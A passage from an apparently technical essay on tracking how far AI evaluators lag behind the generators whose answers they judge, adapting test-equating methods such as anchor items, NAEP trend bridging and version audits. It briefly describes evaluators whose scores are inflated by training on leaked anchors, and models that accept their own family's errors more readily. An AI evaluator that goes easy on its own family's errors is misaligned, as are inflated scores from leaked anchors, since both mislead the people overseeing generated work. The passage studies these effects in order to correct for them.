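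difficulty on the first scale = 1.09 × difficulty on the second scale + 0.29.

The same conversion then applies to every new item and every skill in the second analysis. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) already uses a related method for AI benchmarks, adding new datasets to an existing scale while keeping the values for earlier questions fixed.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives the usual advice on choosing anchors. There should be at least 20, or enough to make up 20% of the test, and they should resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. They should appear in similar positions in both versions, and testers should look for anchors that behave differently from the rest. A round of 1,000 response pairs would therefore need about 200 retained pairs, covering every subject and several generators. Cook and Eignor also warn that no method of this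 kind works between tests that differ greatly in difficulty or content, so the problems should get harder gradually, with overlap between rounds.

An anchor's difficulty can change even if its wording doesn't. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what US students know, had a science question about acid rain. Kolen reports in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that this question became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science.

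If an AI evaluator has trained on the retained pairs used as anchors, its accuracy on them can overstate its skill. In the example, suppose leaked anchors raise the second evaluator's accuracy on the first generator's answers from 89% to 92%. Its skill would appear to be 2.44 instead of 2.1, and monthly growth would appear to be 0.157 instead of 0.1. The shortfall on the second generator's new answers is still 0.2, so the lag would come out at 1.3 months instead of 2, and evaluation would look closer to keeping up than it is. The operator should keep the anchors private and drop any on which new evaluators gain far more than they do on comparable pairs.

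NAEP also learned how much small changes in procedure can matter. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores at ages 9 and 17 appeared to fall implausibly far, and investigators traced the fall to changes in the assessment itself. According to Education Week (1990), they blamed the use of old questions in a new context and concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. To protect its trends, NAEP tested some students, called bridge samples, under nearly the old conditions. Evaluators who change the prompts or tools in a series could do the same by running one round with both the old and new versions.

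When possible, testing every evaluator on every generator's answers is a stronger design than using anchors. Moses calls the equivalent for people the single-group design, in which the same people take both versions of a test. It needs fewer test-takers for the same precision, but people get tired, and what they learn from the first version may help them on the second. A model that starts each judgment afresh has neither problem. Anchors are mainly needed once the old evaluators are no longer available.

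### A protocol for each round

**Problems and answers.** Each round begins with new problems that either date from after the training cutoff of every model in the round or have been kept private since they were written. All available generators, old and new, attempt them the same number of times. The newest generator also attempts the retained problems. The operator should record, for each generator, how many problems yielded no pair.

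Every evaluator judges every generator's pairs in both orders. Each generator has 1,090 pairs, enough to detect a five-point fall in accuracy. Four generations therefore require 16 × 1,090 × 2 = 34,880 verdicts, and a fifth adds 19,620. Picking the best evaluator on half of the problems and scoring it on the other half keeps luck from inflating its score.

A new version of an evaluator counts as a new evaluator. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models as essay graders and found that one upgrade within a model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. One version became unavailable during the study. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts the study found. An unchanged average score doesn't guarantee that two versions agree either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals.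 After Mistral-Small was upgraded, 59% of the proposals in its top 30% had not been there before the upgrade. They recommend an audit of about 200 calls on known cases before a new version scores anything important.

**Budget and tools.** Moses lists equal conditions, including the time and aids allowed, among the requirements for comparing two tests. For an evaluator, these conditions are the amount of computation, the prompt, and the tools, especially whether it may run code. The operator could test each evaluator with and without code execution and treat the results as two separate series. The budget also needs a fixed unit. A limit of ten cents per pair buys more computation as prices fall, so part of the measured progress would come from cheaper computing. A company choosing an evaluator may want to include that effect, but a token limit would be better for measuring progress in skill.

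Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, so results from evaluators in the generator's own family should be reported separately. The main lag measure would use the best evaluator from another family.

Auditors check a random sample of labels, including some that no evaluator disputes, before anyone calculates a lag. If 3% of the labels on the second generator's pairs were wrong, the evaluator's measured accuracy would fall from 79% to 77%, and the lag would rise from two months to three.

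If the operator has 1,090 independent pairs for each generator, the fourth generator's 6-month lag has a 95% interval of about 4.2 to 7.8 months. Almost half of the variance comes from the growth rate, which limits how much collecting more of the newest answers would narrow the interval. With only 92 pairs, as in TASTE, the interval would run from about 0 to 12 months.

Linking rounds adds uncertainty that these figures leave out. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) handles this by repeating the link for many plausible sets of estimates, so the final intervals include the uncertainty in the anchors. A simpler method is to draw a new random sample of problems from the data, redo the whole calculation, and repeat this a thousand times. Each sample should be made up of whole problems, because pairs from one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

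### When generators stop making errors

When a generator makes almost no errors, evaluators have almost nothing to find. GPT-6 Astra gave no false proofs in 168 responses to one month's BrokenArXiv questions. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent attempts, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 1.8%. The operator can publish that limit but can't calculate a lag from it, and repeating the previous round's lag would be misleading.

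The series then needs harder problems, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to add them. Its anchor set keeps only items on which at least one reference model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong for the set, the method generates items near the limit of that model's ability and places them on the existing scale.

Evaluators can outgrow a set of answers too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top five models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. In the example, the first generator's answers are nearly saturated by month 18. Another six months of progress would raise accuracy on them only from 96% to 98%, whereas the previous six months raised accuracy on the third generator's answers from 75% to 85%. The operator should then measure growth in skill on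 more recent answers and retire most of the old ones.

A growing lag doesn't always mean that more errors get through, because newer generators may make fewer errors. The lag is therefore best reported with the generator's error rate.

### When no evaluator reaches the standard

At month 18 of the example, no evaluator meets the standard for the newest generator. Its six-month lag is a forecast and should be labeled as one in the series. If there is still no such evaluator by month 22, the entry becomes "more than four months". Leaving such generators out of an average would hide the worst cases. In this example, the average would be two months because it would cover only the first three generators and omit the fourth, which has the longest lag.

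The difficulty estimate for the fourth generator, the newest, is also the least certain. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Results from later evaluators may likewise show that the fourth generator's answers were easier to judge than they first seemed, so its lag should stay provisional for at least one more round.

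Evaluators may never reach a high standard, because wrong labels can put it out of reach even for a perfect evaluator and because evaluators might level off on hard problems. When skill barely grows, the formula divides by a number close to zero and gives a lag of many years with a very wide interval. The series should then show the standard as unmet, with no sign that evaluators are approaching it. A lower standard, such as 75%, can still give a lag in months.

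### What each release should contain

- The full table of accuracies, with the number of pairs behind each figure and how often each evaluator reversed its verdict when the order changed. For answers judged one at a time, it should give the true positive and true negative rates.
- Same-generation accuracy and the lag at two or more standards, with intervals. Forecasts and unmet standards should be marked as such.
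- The release date of the first evaluator that met each standard.
- Separate results for evaluators from the generator's own family.
- Each generator's error rate, its number of attempts per problem, and the number of problems that yielded no pair.
- The exact model versions, the budget, the tools, and whether evaluators could run code. The prompts can follow once the operator has replaced them.
- The number of anchors, any that the operator dropped and why, and the lag calculated both with and without them.
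- The number of labels that auditors checked and changed, with scores before and after the changes.
- Earlier rounds recalculated with the corrected labels, next to the figures originally published.
- The retired problems, with their answers, labels and verdicts, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.
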